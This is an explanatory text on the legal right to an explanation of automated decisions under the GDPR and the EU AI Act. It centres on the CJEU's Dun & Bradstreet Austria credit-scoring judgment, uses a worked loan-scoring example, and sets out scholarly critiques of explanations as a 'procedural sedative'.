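There are three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

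Article 15 lets Lena request the information she needs to do that. She can ask whether the bank makes automated decisions about her and, if so, get "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for her. The bank must also provide this kind of information when it obtains her data, even if she doesn't ask. It was unclear for years what "meaningful" required.

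### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating business, that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its credit assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had told her nothing about its method except that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

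In October 2019, an Austrian federal court decided that the company had broken the GDPR. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. She sued again. The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, and received a list:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
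- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR gave her a right to all this information.

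### Why a formula isn't enough

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The explanation has to be concise, easy to find and easy to understand, and the company must give one even if its method is complicated.

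The judges started from the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the law's language versions. The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one relevant, and the Spanish one stresses importance. They decided that all these meanings apply together. They then considered the information's purpose, which is to help people understand the reasons for a decision. People need that understanding to properly contest the decision or give their view of it.

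So a company can't satisfy the law by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one Dana got from the Minecraft robot's decision tree.

An invented formula for Lena's loan shows the difference:

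S = 430 + 10Y − 60M

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula 430 + 10Y − 60M, where Y is the number of years an applicant has lived at their address and M is the number of missed payments on record. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 440. Lena has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment, so she scores 430 + 20 − 60 = 390. If the bank sends her only the formula, she doesn't know what it entered for Y and M, or what the pass mark is. A real formula could have dozens of terms.

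Suppose the bank writes, "Our records show one missed payment, in March 2024. Without it, we would have accepted you." Lena can check this against her own bank statements. If the missed payment was a previous tenant's, she knows what to dispute and what evidence to send. The bank could also truthfully write, "If you had lived at your address for seven years, we would have accepted you," since that would bring her to exactly 440. This gives her nothing to correct, though she might argue that the rule is unfair to people who move for work. Both explanations are short, accurate and easy to understand, and the bank chooses which to send.

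The judgment doesn't settle that choice. *Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026), an article in the Tilburg Law Review, argues more broadly that the CJEU left open what counts as meaningful information. The article turns to computer science and US standards agencies for more concrete guidelines.

### When the method is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's other defence was secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU decided that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because somebody has to weigh the interests in each case.

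A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. That can be all of it, some of it or presumably, for a particular item, none, but CK should still learn something. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

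This procedure has an advantage for laypeople because an official with access to experts may examine material they couldn't have understood anyway. It also takes time. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, which sent the dispute back to the Vienna court.

### What Article 86 adds

If Tomas considers the software's advice and then refuses the loan himself, the GDPR right doesn't apply because the decision isn't solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can cover this case. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in an Annex III area, other than critical infrastructure, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of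 the decision.

The part about the AI's role is useful in itself. If Lena learns that the software only checked her income and Tomas judged the rest, she knows to argue with Tomas. Article 26 should also help, because it will require deployers in these areas to tell people that such a system is being used on them. Without that notice, Lena might never think to ask.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

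On paper, the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so someone who demanded an explanation today would probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet. How a court would rule on that is hard to predict. The exemption for older systems may well limit this right too, since its wording covers the whole Act.

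### Do the duties grow with autonomy?

They mostly don't. The table gives one reading of how the two rights to an explanation would apply once the high-risk rules are in force.

| Situation | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses Lena a loan and nobody reviews it | Yes | Only for anything the GDPR doesn't cover |
| Tomas refuses the loan after weighing the software's advice | Probably not | Yes |
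| Software rejects Lena as a tenant and nobody reviews it | Probably | Probably not, unless it rates her credit |
| Rosa's agent deletes an email from Lena | No | No |

The GDPR right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. On the ten-step scale of automation, it does not apply at step 5, where a person approves each decision, but it does at step 7, where the machine acts and then reports. The person affected is entitled to no more explanation at step 10 than at step 7.

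Whether a decision counts as automated is open to dispute. A clerk who approves every refusal unread, out of approval fatigue, is hardly making a decision. In SCHUFA (2023), the CJEU decided that certain preparatory steps can also count as automated decisions. This matters for credit scores because one company often calculates the score and another turns the customer down.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends mainly on the area in which a system is used. Lena has the same right whether the lending software advises Tomas or replaces him, but she has no right under this article if a very autonomous system treats her badly in an area that isn't on the list. Tying the right to the area of use is close to what Hauptman's participants wanted, which was more explanation of riskier actions, although a fixed list of areas is a crude measure of risk.

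Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider whose software refuses loans by itself should therefore build in stronger oversight than one whose software only gives advice. But this duty concerns Tomas, and it could lead to a second reviewer or a lower limit on loan amounts without the bank telling Lena anything more.

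### A sedative or a means of challenge

Some critics of the judgment wanted more for people like CK. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that explanations may calm people without helping them contest anything. The company selects the explanation and has an interest in avoiding blame. Different methods can also produce contradictory explanations of the same complex model. Metikoš cites research in which people valued being informed and heard even when this didn't affect the outcome. Lena, for example, might receive a considerate letter, feel fairly treated and drop a complaint she would have won.

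Metikoš also slightly overstates the problem in writing that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. The CJEU requires the principles "actually applied", and it decided that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal. A company that invents a reason therefore breaks the law, but Lena can't tell whether one has. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let CK or someone advising her recalculate the score. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need, so they could check an explanation on a person's behalf, but Metikoš considers them already overloaded and expects companies to use the trade secret procedure to delay.

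Metikoš's preferred remedy is to use simple models in high-stakes decisions, so that the rule itself is the explanation, as it was with the Minecraft robot. Courts could perhaps read such a requirement into Article 86, but its wording doesn't mention simple models, and Metikoš accepts that this would take a radically different interpretation.

Consumer groups and some officials defend the right to an explanation because it helps people challenge decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people who can't see why a decision went against them can't challenge it, even when it is discriminatory or wrong. The Austrian Sozialministerium's guide for companies, *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

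This reply is convincing for explanations that include something a person can dispute. Lena can't dispute a missed payment that she has never heard of. But "equal weighting" gives a person nothing to dispute. The reply also holds only if somebody will listen. Mike (2026), a legal scholar in Budapest, concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary if people are to contest decisions, but insufficient without real human oversight and other safeguards.

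The explanation Lena gets therefore depends partly on the one Tomas gets. When she writes back that the missed payment wasn't hers, he needs to know that the software can confuse two tenants at one address, and he needs the authority to reverse the refusal. If he can only rerun the software on the same data, she will get the same answer.
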